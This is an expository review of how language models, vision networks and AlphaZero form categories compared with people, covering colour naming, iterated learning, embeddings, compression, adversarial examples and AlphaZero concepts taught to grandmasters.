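In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) traced language models' handling of categories to their training text. They took 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and *fast*, and measured the probability models gave *fast* after "Airplanes are" and after longer phrases. A model that uses the category flexibly should raise that probability for airplanes with strong engines and lower it for those with broken ones. The smallest model, from the Pythia family, made the first adjustment 82 per cent of the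 time, but the largest Pythia and OLMo 3 models did little better than chance. Mun and colleagues suspect that large models memorise the bare rule, such as "airplanes are fast". Models also used a category less flexibly if their training text often stated the rule outright.

To test whether the text was the cause, the researchers added invented facts, such as "pezzdens are fast", to children's stories and trained a small model on them. As before, repeating the bare statement made the model less flexible, while a mixture of examples, exceptions and explanations helped. So what a model learns about a category depends on how people write about it as well as how often they mention it.

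### Colour names in English

Colour allows a closer comparison with people. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tested 39 models from six families (Gemini, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Olmo 2 and GPT-2). They gave each model the 330 colour chips of the World Color Survey one at a time, as sRGB codes, the three numbers that screens use for the amounts of red, green and blue light. For each chip, the model had to choose one of 14 English colour terms.

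Larger models did better, as did instruction-tuned ones, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash and the tuned Gemma 3 27B came closest to English speakers, though neither matched them exactly. Many smaller or untuned models produced no coherent categories, and even the tuned Llama 3.3 70B fell short. All these models were trained on a great deal of English text, so training on text about colours is evidently not enough for a model to name them well from numbers.

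In saved versions of Olmo 2 32B, the match between the model's colour naming and English rose only slightly during the first stage of training, on up to 6 trillion tokens. It then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage, which included instruction data. Such a quick change suggests that the model had already learned a lot about colour words and was now learning to use that information to answer a question.

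Two models that failed to reproduce English colour categories, Olmo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, divided the colours somewhat like speakers of Mayoruna, a language in the World Color Survey. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may still have human-like colour categories. But the resemblance may be weak evidence for this, because a model that merges some English categories will have a small colour vocabulary, and small colour vocabularies tend to resemble one another.

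### Invented words for unnamed numbers

To test models without relying on English words, Imel and Zaslavsky repeated Xu and colleagues' colour chains with a model in place of each person. The model's prompt contained six examples of each invented word, such as *Tovo* or *Feglu*, each pairing the word with three numbers described only as "features". The model then chose a word for each of the 330 chips, with its ten most recent answers also in the prompt.

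The researchers started chains with two to six words from the same random examples that Xu and colleagues had given people, and added a harder version with 14 words and 84 examples. The model's weights never changed, so every generation was the same model with a different prompt.

All four models in the main experiment turned the random labels into more efficient systems that looked more like human languages. The models, all instruction-tuned, were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the change took about four generations, roughly as in the human chains. Gemini's final systems covered much the same range of complexity as the languages of the World Color Survey, while the other three models ended with simpler systems.

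Imel and Zaslavsky also ran 20 chains with smaller models, which had 3 to 7 billion parameters. Nineteen chains ended with one word for everything, and the other ended with two words. A bottleneck therefore doesn't produce useful categories by itself, even in a learner trained on far more text than any person reads. The learner also has to be good at generalising from the examples it is given.

Two comparisons support the result for Gemini. When the researchers shifted its final systems around the hue circle, the systems became less efficient and less like real languages. This test was less conclusive for the other three models. In the 14-word chains, the researchers also compared the models with a simple program that gave each chip the label of the example with the closest numbers. Gemini did better than this program on every measure, but the open models matched human languages less well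 than the program did.

### What the models may have known already

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficiency and were not merely imitating their training data. The experiment rules out the simplest kind of imitation, since no text says which colours are *Feglu*. But the models may still have recognised the numbers as colours. Web pages are full of sRGB codes, often next to colour names, and a model that recognises a code for dark red can use what it learned about red in training to group other chips with it.

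Some of the study's own results point this way. The researchers repeated the English naming task with CIELAB coordinates, which reflect human judgements of similarity better than sRGB does. All four of the best models did worse with these coordinates, which should have helped if the models were simply grouping colours by how alike people find them. The researchers used only sRGB in the chains. Gemini's success against the nearest-example program shows that Gemini was using more than the distances between numbers, but the extra information could have been knowledge of human colour words.

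*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides separate evidence that a model's language component affects its colour categories. The researchers compared four versions of InternVL that had the same visual component but language components of different sizes. The versions differed noticeably in the colour words they used for pictures.

A language model that absorbed a bias from text still has that bias. In Griffiths and Kalish's theory, a chain of samplers reveals the learner's prior regardless of its origin. Xu and colleagues' participants also knew English, so language may have shaped their biases too. Infants provide a partial check for people, because they respond to some colour boundaries before they can speak. Imel and Zaslavsky acknowledge that the origin of the models' bias is unclear. A comparable check for models would be to train one on text without colour words or colour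 codes and then run the same chains.

Julie Kallini and colleagues did something similar for grammar. They trained GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, some with unnatural word orders, and every altered version was harder for the models to learn. These models had no earlier knowledge of English, so the difference must come from how they learn. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply in a debate about language models and linguistics, uses this result to argue that networks have biases that suit human language, but it doesn't claim that they have every bias humans have.

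Language models evidently lack some human categories. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people who learned a new verb from active sentences used it in passive ones almost without exception, even without evidence of its meaning. Language models generalised quite differently. A model can therefore be trained on an enormous amount of human language without extending a new word as people do.

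### The circles again

Imel and Zaslavsky also gave Gemini the circles from Carr and colleagues' experiment, which vary in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini performed poorly when they described each circle by two numbers. They think this is because colours are often written as numbers online, whereas probably no text links these pairs of numbers to anything visible. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the colour chains depended partly on the model's training text.

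Gemini did form compact categories when given pictures of the circles. In the four chains the researchers show, each with up to four words, the categories depend on both size and angle. Human chains mostly lost words, and those that kept more than one divided the circles by a single feature.

This difference could matter, because Carr and colleagues took the human stripes as evidence of a preference for simple systems over informative ones. But four chains are very few, and the researchers published no efficiency scores for them. People also had to remember their examples, while the model had them in its prompt. People might use both features more often if they could look back at the examples, as they could in the colour study.

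### Broad categories and typical members

Naming tasks show only which words a model chooses. Researchers can also examine its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of more than 40 models with people's judgements about 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The judgements came from 1970s psychology experiments. The models had up to 72 billion parameters and included the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families. The study did not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because outsiders can't see their embeddings.

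The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories. They then scored how well the groups matched the categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, and the even older Word2Vec and GloVe also did well. Since such simple systems can recover many human categories, much of the information must be easy to extract from patterns of which words occur near one another.

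The models did worse within categories. People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers tested whether the embedding of *robin* was also closer to that of *bird*. The correlation between this closeness and human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The models may lack a human sense of typicality, or they may have one that distance from the category's name doesn't capture.

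More recent studies also find a better match for some categories than for others:

- *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared how models and people arrange 128 concepts. The arrangements agreed better for furniture and containers than for animals and food. This is surprising if categories of animals owe more to the world, though the comparison was about how items relate within a category.
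- *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on the colours people associate with words. The models often found the right broad colour, such as for *banana* and *pumpkin*, but missed the particular shade people agree on. Some chose the same blue for *apple*, *axolotl* and *toad*.
- *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) looked for moral categories inside 23 models. All of them represented sanctity and degradation as opposites, but 18 represented care and harm as somewhat alike. People write about care and harm in many of the same contexts, which may be why.

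### Does more compression make categories more human?

Shani and colleagues argue that models and people differ because models compress information more aggressively. They score a division of items $X$ into groups $C$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \times \text{distortion}$$

The first term is the number of bits a group label gives about which item it refers to. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. A lower score is better, and the researchers set $\beta$ to 1. This score uses distances between embeddings where the Information Bottleneck uses a listener.

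The groups that k-means found in the models' embeddings always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards statistical efficiency, while people keep categories that look inefficient but support flexible reasoning.

A small example shows a problem with this conclusion. Suppose a model places five animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the penguin at 5, the salmon at 6 and the tuna at 7. The penguin is near the fish because texts about it often mention swimming.

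| Groups | Bits | Distortion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow, penguin / salmon, tuna | 0.97 | 2.9 | 3.87 |
| Robin, sparrow / penguin, salmon, tuna | 0.97 | 0.5 | 1.47 |

The second division scores better, although it puts the penguin with the fish. K-means searches for groups with low distortion, so it will tend to find that division. Nobody designed human categories to minimise distances between embeddings. So the comparison shows that human categories don't exactly follow the clusters in these embeddings, which was already clear from the imperfect match. It is weaker evidence that people and models differ in how strongly they compress.

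Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, describe the whole of a model's first training stage as lossy compression. An MP3 file saves space by leaving out sounds that people can hardly hear. In a similar way, they argue, a language model keeps the information that helps it predict the next text and discards much of the rest. They measure efficiency by the ratio

$$\frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}$$

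where $X$ is the preceding text, $Y$ is the text that follows and $Z$ is the model's internal state. The ratio is 1 if everything the model keeps about the past is useful for predicting what comes next.

In OLMo 2 7B, information about the following text rose early in training, and then the model slowly discarded details of the preceding text that didn't help. The 32-billion-parameter version followed the same path, but the 1-billion-parameter version drifted away from the limit in the later phase. Across 47 open models, those with a higher ratio tended to score better on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions (correlation 0.52). Shani and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between their own score and performance on a standard test of knowledge.

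These findings are compatible because the two groups measured compression of different things. Conklin and colleagues measured how efficiently a model represents text for prediction, and they didn't compare its categories with human ones. A model could predict text very well and still represent *penguin* as closer to *salmon* than to *robin*.

A colour vocabulary that wastes few of the bits it keeps resembles human ones only if it also keeps about as much information as they do. The small models whose chains ended with one word for everything had vocabularies that kept no information about colour and were nothing like a human language. Yet such vocabularies lie exactly on the Information Bottleneck limit, as in the human circle chains. Gemini's systems were also close to the limit, but they kept about as much information as human vocabularies do.

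As OLMo-7B was trained, compression and agreement with human categories increased together. Shani and colleagues examined 57 saved versions of the model. Its agreement with human categories rose quickly to about 0.45 over the first 100,000 steps, then kept improving slowly while the model reorganised itself into a more efficient form. This is only one model, but it gives little support to the idea that compression makes categories less human.

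### Models trained on other models' text

Language models inherit human categories from text, but models now generate a growing share of the text that later models learn from. When models learn repeatedly from such text, their output can become repetitive and lose rare forms, which researchers call model collapse. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) treat this process as iterated learning and ask whether it follows the same pattern as iterated learning in people.

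The researchers used two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text. Every learner therefore started with the same biases, as the mathematical theory assumes, and only the text passed from one generation to the next.

In one version, the next model learned from all the passages. In another, a larger model first scored each passage by how well a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. The next model then learned from only the top-scoring 70 per cent. The table shows results for LLaMA-2. Systematicity measures how far sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical structures.

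| Generation | Systematicity, all text kept | Systematicity, best text kept | Regular English verb forms, all text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written start | 0.41 | 0.41 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 75% |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 87% |

The verbs changed much as Kirby's account of human languages predicts. Rare irregular forms disappeared first. *Wringed* had replaced *wrung* by the third generation, while the more common *went* mostly survived to the end. Rare sentence types also lost the most diversity. The rarest quarter kept 32 per cent of what it started with, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter.

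Systematicity rose and then fell. Guo and colleagues compare this pattern with chains of human learners in which nobody has to communicate. Keeping a random 70 per cent of the passages didn't prevent the fall, so preventing it depended on which passages were kept. With only 5,000 passages per generation, systematicity peaked after one or two generations instead of three, which fits the idea that a narrower bottleneck speeds up the process.

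The comparison with communication is less convincing. The scoring model was trained on human text, so it may have preserved structure by selecting the passages that looked most human. Guo and colleagues found the same effect with a scoring model from a different family, but that model was also trained on human text. They also began one chain with artificially regular text, to check that the early rise in systematicity wasn't just the removal of irregularities. Systematicity rose again, but only from 0.52 to 0.54.

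The experiment measured grammar, so it doesn't show what happens to categories of objects or colours. It does show that learning first from a vast amount of human writing, as each new copy had, isn't enough to keep a model's language human. Ten rounds of training on models' text still changed how the copies wrote.

### People and models making a language together

If people and models have different biases, a language they build together might suit one side better than the other. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an invented language for 27 pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. Fifteen pairs of people, 15 pairs of Llama 3 70B models and 15 mixed pairs used the language to describe pictures to each other. The listener had to pick the right picture from four.

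Each player first learned random words for 15 of the pictures. After training, people could reproduce only about 10 per cent of the words, while the model, which had the words in its prompt, reproduced 45 per cent. In the game, human pairs improved from 52 to 80 per cent correct over four rounds. Mixed pairs reached about 66 per cent, so they could communicate, though less well.

Pairs of models tended to use longer words and to use the same word for several pictures. Only 62 per cent of their words were unique, compared with 84 per cent for human pairs. The need to communicate had helped people keep their words distinct in the triangle experiments, but it had less effect on the models. The researchers suggest that their instructions may not have stressed communication enough, or that the models used clues in the wrong answers that people missed.

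Human-model pairs developed languages more like those of human pairs than those of model pairs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is the more flexible partner. That seems right, since the model could check its prompt for any new word its partner introduced, while people had to rely on memory. So in a mixed population, the more limited learner may have more influence on the language.

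The people saw pictures, but the model received descriptions that gave the color as a word, such as "orange", and the shape as a number. The researchers had already divided the pictures into human categories for it. The model only had to find words for those categories, so the experiment can't show whether it would have formed the categories itself.

*GlossoGen* (2026) tested newer models in more complex group tasks. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4.6 models developed their own languages, but Llama 3.3 70B showed no sign of moving away from English. When Llama joined a group that already had a language made by Sonnet, it did much worse than stronger newcomers, but it still learned part of the language. It did better the more of the group's past conversation it could see. Such a model evidently finds it easier to learn a new system from examples than to invent one, and a model that can't invent one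 keeps using the words and categories it learned from people.

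## What concepts do machines form without human language, and can people learn them?

Language models get human categories from text, but a network can also learn from pictures or by playing a game. Its categories then can't come from anything people wrote, although people may still influence them by choosing or labelling the pictures.

### Colour borders in a network that recognises objects

In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, Jelmer de Vries and three colleagues looked for colour categories in a network that nobody had taught about colour. It had learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, into 1,000 kinds of object. They kept what it had learned in every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal activity into an answer.

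The researchers trained a new last layer for the network to classify the colour of a printed word, using a few narrow bands of hue. Then they tested it on every hue and recorded the boundaries where its answers changed. If the network had no colour categories, the boundary between a red band and a yellow band should fall about halfway between them and move when they move, but if it had categories, the boundary should stay in the same place. The researchers shifted the bands to 150 positions and repeated this with four to nine bands, which took 900 rounds of training.

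The changes mostly stayed in place, at about seven borders around the circle of hues. A second method, which searched for the borders that made colours easiest to learn, found nearly the same ones. The two methods differed mainly on the border between green and turquoise, where people also vary most. Ten people who did a similar matching task on a tablet had broadly similar borders, though two of them co-wrote the paper.

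De Vries and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the same photographs to distinguish natural scenes from man-made ones. This network had some fixed borders too, but they didn't divide the hues as people do. Both networks were trained on the same colours, so the colours alone can't explain the human-like borders, and the task must have mattered. However, the scene network had only two answers to choose from and may have needed less information about colour.

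The object network never had to communicate about colour, so such borders don't require communication about colour. But its object labels came from people. If people have separate names for lemons and limes, separating yellow from green helps a network that must tell them apart. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a learner would do without any human categories.

Few studies isolate the effect of language. The monkeys in the picture-sorting study by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues behaved most like networks trained without language, but those networks also differed from the language-trained ones in other ways. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* describes 16 brain-like networks that learned colours and word forms. The researchers gave shades of the same colour input patterns that shared 22.8 per cent of their active neurons, compared with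 5 per cent for blue and green, so the input already contained much of the category structure.

### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

A network can label almost every photograph the way people do and still rely on different evidence. Researchers can change the pixels of a dog picture so slightly that people don't notice, yet the network classifies the altered picture as a cat. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example.

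In 2019, many researchers regarded these errors as flaws in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks were using real patterns in the pictures that people can't make sense of. They defined a feature as any number $f(x)$ that one can calculate from a picture $x$, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. Let $y$ be $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. A feature is useful if

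$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

and robustly useful if this remains true after the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose a typical cat scores 0.8 for ear shape and 0.9 for a faint texture. A network adds the two scores to get 1.7, and any positive total means "cat". A small change to the pixels might lower the ear score by only 0.1 but the texture score by 2. The total becomes $0.7 - 1.1 = -0.4$, so the network labels the image "dog", although the ears look the same.

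To test whether such textures predict anything, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly until a network gave it a different, randomly chosen label. They then trained a new network only on the altered pictures, with these wrong labels. To a person, the pictures looked like dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs, but the new network still classified ordinary photographs well. It could have learned to do this only if the faint patterns that made the first network label a dog as a cat also occur in photographs of real cats.

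Later work limits the claim without overturning it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates errors that arise from such patterns from errors that seem to be flaws in one particular network. Networks may have room for so many patterns because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that training on adversarial examples makes networks drop features. In an artificial dataset where the researchers knew which features were fragile, the networks dropped exactly those.

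Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the fragile patterns help with anything besides predicting labels. They made one set of pictures that contained only robust features and another that contained only fragile ones, and trained networks on each in four ways. One way used labels, while the other three didn't. In one of those three, for example, the network learned to restore pictures after the researchers had added noise. The researchers then tested how well each network's internal activity could be used to classify pictures, as a percentage of the accuracy reached with ordinary pictures. These are two of the results for a set of small photographs called Tiny-ImageNet:

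| Training | Robust features only | Fragile features only |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels | 88% | 65% |
| Removing noise | 86% | 14% |

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts for one kind of training, not real features. But a pattern that predicts the labels of new photographs is still a regularity in those photographs, even if it is useful for little else. People use vision for much more than naming things, which may be one reason they rely on other features.

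People may also be unable to see the patterns well enough to use them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether we would use them in our own categories if we could see them well enough. It also discusses experiments with two types of adversarial picture in which people agreed with the machine's label more often than chance, so the boundary between human and machine features isn't perfectly sharp.

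### Looking at several resolutions at once

If a learner's limits affect which patterns it uses, changing those limits should change its errors. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) based such a change on the human eye. Our eyes constantly make tiny movements and see sharply only near the centre of view. We therefore recognise a cat from many slightly different, partly blurred images, whereas a standard network gets one still picture.

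The researchers gave their network four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. They added random noise to each copy and slightly changed its position, contrast and colour. The network had to give one answer for all four, so a pattern that appeared only in the finest detail was less useful.

The researchers then altered pictures step by step until the network gave a chosen answer, allowing each pixel to change by up to half the full range of brightness. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the procedure added a dark outline and used the cloud's white as snow. An elephant became a dinosaur by turning green and spiky, and a pear became two apples when an edge appeared down the middle. When they started from a plain grey square, the result looked like the chosen object, whereas the same procedure produces something like noise with a standard network.

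Fort and Lakshminarayanan expected a network with such understandable errors to resist small, invisible changes, and a standard test seemed to confirm this. But *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's randomness and its way of combining answers had made damaging changes hard to find. When the search was more thorough, the network's accuracy on altered pictures fell from 62 to 11 per cent with ten kinds of object, and from 48 to 14 per cent with 100 kinds. Some of the damaging changes made sense to people, such as one that made a cat more like a dog, but others didn't.

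The new training therefore moved the network only part of the way towards human vision. Standard networks also have some features that people recognise, though what people can understand in a network depends partly on how they search it. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan built their changes to an image from several resolutions and added noise and small shifts, even networks with ordinary training produced recognisable pictures.

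These results suggest that photographs contain more usable regularities than people use, and that a constraint on the learner changes which ones it relies on. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network moved towards the features people use because of how it received pictures, without having to teach another network, so the constraint doesn't have to be a teaching bottleneck.

### What AlphaZero learned by itself

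Most of these image networks learned from labels that people had chosen. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess without human games or advice. It started with the rules and played against itself until it was stronger than any human. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to explore continuations before choosing a move.

AlphaZero came to represent many concepts that human players use. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many of them from the network's internal activity. Many became predictable around the time in training when the program's opening play was developing fastest. People hadn't taught AlphaZero these, so the concepts probably reflect the structure of chess itself. This is good evidence that a shared world can lead very different learners to some of the same concepts.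 However, a concept that researchers can predict from a network's activity may not affect how it plays.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represented each concept in the network by a list of numbers, $v$. If $z$ is the network's activity for a position, the product $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present.

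To find $v$, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered. If it preferred a sequence because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present there. The researchers therefore looked for the $v$ that solves

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \;\text{ for all } t \text{ and } j$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the activity at step $t$ of the preferred sequence and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the activity at the same step of a worse sequence that begins at step $j$. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in $v$, makes most of them zero and so removes irrelevant information. A list containing only zeros would also satisfy the condition, but it wouldn't represent anything. If AlphaZero preferred a sequence because it avoided something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed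 the inequality.

The researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because these positions were likely to involve things the program had learned only recently.

### Keeping what another network could learn

The search produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether they could teach each concept to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to match the finished program's choices in some of these positions and tested it on others.

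Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so students were also trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. They improved much more with examples of the concept. In 50 rounds of training on a small set of these examples, students reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

The next test was whether the concept was new to people. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. They then tried to rebuild each $v$ from the main patterns of activity in each set:

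$$\text{novelty} = \text{error using human games} - \text{error using AlphaZero's games}$$

The researchers kept a concept only if it fit AlphaZero's games with less error than human games, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first test. A human player might still have thought of one of the remaining concepts without ever getting to use it.

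The first test had removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link this figure to their choice of a student that didn't already know the concept, so it doesn't show that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. The procedure also discards anything that can't be taught, and it searches only for concepts that a simple list of numbers can represent. Researchers can use it to find new concepts that others can learn, but not to count the concepts that nobody else could learn.

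### Four grandmasters learn from examples

The researchers then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four of the world's best players. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave for taking part.

Each player first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations, but without a name or description for any concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

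| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Everyone improved, though the fourth player only slightly. Players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

One of the successful concepts was to improve the position of one's own pieces while creating weaknesses in the opponent's position for later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around the opponent's king, so the extra bishop move isn't wasted. In one continuation, White can then give up the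 queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but not in a later one, rejecting a pawn advance because the opponent could try to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues concluded that this player hadn't learned the concept.

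The evidence that people learned specific concepts is promising but weak. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. Players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers taught some student networks random positions to control for general improvement, but they had no comparison group of grandmasters. They call the result a proof of concept.

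It's also hard to say how new the concepts are. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The new part seems to be how AlphaZero combines such ideas and when it uses them. One grandmaster called a plan "not natural" but, after seeing it, could explain why it worked.

Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero have different priors about which ideas matter in a position. Human players learn rules such as controlling the centre, developing their pieces and protecting the king. AlphaZero wasn't taught these rules and gives less weight to the value of pieces. It also assumes a perfect opponent and loses nothing by winning slowly, whereas people get tired and often simplify a good position to reduce the risk of mistakes. The human rules are short and easy to teach, which could be another reason they survive, but the study didn't test this.

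### Finding words for machine concepts

The grandmasters could learn from examples because they already knew so much about chess. In other fields, people might need words for what a machine has learned. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like existing ones, because its words already have meanings. They suggest that a truly new concept might need a new word.

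A coined word wouldn't explain a concept by itself, since people would still need examples or a definition to know when to use it. Good definitions are also hard to write. Schut and colleagues describe one of AlphaZero's concepts as roughly about moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. A player who knew only this description could apply it to many moves unrelated to the concept.

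The researchers also tried to explain new concepts by relating them to familiar ones. They drew a graph linking concepts by how strongly they were related and how often they occurred together. The graph linked the concept in the bishop puzzle to gaining space and recapturing pieces. This partly explains the plan, but many ordinary plans also involve space and recapturing, so the links don't identify what is distinctive about AlphaZero's version.

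Even familiar concepts are hard to locate exactly inside the network, and a translation that relies on them will contain the resulting errors. In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues used human labels to find lists of numbers representing known chess concepts, then checked them on new positions. In one of the network's later layers, the condition that defined each concept held 99 per cent of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board and 92 per cent for a set of strategic themes, but only 76 per cent for the concepts used by Stockfish, another chess program.

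A better check is whether a proposed concept changes what someone can do. When the researchers strengthened the activity for a strategic theme inside AlphaZero, the program solved more puzzles on that theme, and the most accurate lists of numbers helped most. For people, the equivalent is the grandmasters' test on new positions. A written explanation could be tested the same way, by giving it to players who haven't seen the examples and counting how many new puzzles they solve.

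## Should AI systems without the teaching bottleneck be expected to use different concepts?

AlphaZero arrived at many human chess concepts without seeing human games, but it also combined ideas in ways that were new to grandmasters. Other AI systems could go either way, so we need an argument before treating the lack of a teaching bottleneck as a reason to expect different concepts. One such argument is:

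1. Human categories owe part of their content to transmission, which amplifies the priors of human learners.
2. An AI system doesn't learn through that kind of transmission, or it has different priors.
3. Nothing else, such as shared data, shared tasks or the structure of the world, leads it to the same categories.
4. Its concepts will therefore differ from human ones.

The conclusion applies only to what teaching contributed to human categories. If people would treat robins as a kind without being taught to, a machine that learned alone might do the same.

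### How much depends on teaching

The evidence that transmission shapes categories is much better for words than for concepts, since people who name containers very differently still sort them alike. It's also unclear whether transmission amplifies people's priors or only reproduces them. If it only reproduces them, a machine with the same priors would tend to invent the same kinds of category without any transmission, so the argument that AI systems would use different concepts would have to rest on their having different priors.

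Lacking the bottleneck would affect an AI system's concepts differently from having different priors. A machine with human priors but millions of examples would have little to guess, so it could keep exceptions and fine distinctions that people lose when they pass a system on. People might find its categories complicated, but many of the main boundaries would probably be familiar. A machine with different priors could draw those boundaries elsewhere.

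AI systems also have limits. Chaabouni and colleagues' networks, for example, developed efficient colour names, apparently because they could send only one word at a time. So a system without human teaching can still face some of the pressures that produce human categories.

### What human text changes

Training on human text mainly undermines the premise that nothing besides the teaching bottleneck leads the system to human categories, because a language model can learn from text the categories that generations of speakers shaped, even if its own priors differ from theirs.

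The argument is therefore much weaker for language models than for a system such as AlphaZero. It still has some force, because a model may be able to predict how people use a category without using that category for anything else. An English speaker can learn which objects Spanish speakers call *frasco* and still sort her own kitchen into jars and bottles. Similarly, a model might use human categories when it writes and different categories when it chooses what to do.

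The agreement also depends on how developers train the model. Human text will have less influence if they replace much of it with other data or reward results that don't require human categories.

### Summaries that many learners might find

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth offers a reason to expect learners to develop similar concepts even without shared text. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world contains summaries, small amounts of information that capture most of what is useful for prediction, and that a wide variety of learners will come to use them.

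Temperature is the standard example. A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, and a full description would give the position and velocity of each one. But once a gas in a sealed container has settled down, almost nothing about one small region except its temperature helps predict the state of a distant region.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned this idea into a theorem. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two distant regions of the gas, and let $\Lambda$ be its temperature. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that once we know $\Lambda$, neither region tells us anything more about the other:

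$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The other is redundancy, which means that either region is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty that remains. For a real gas, both conditions hold only approximately.

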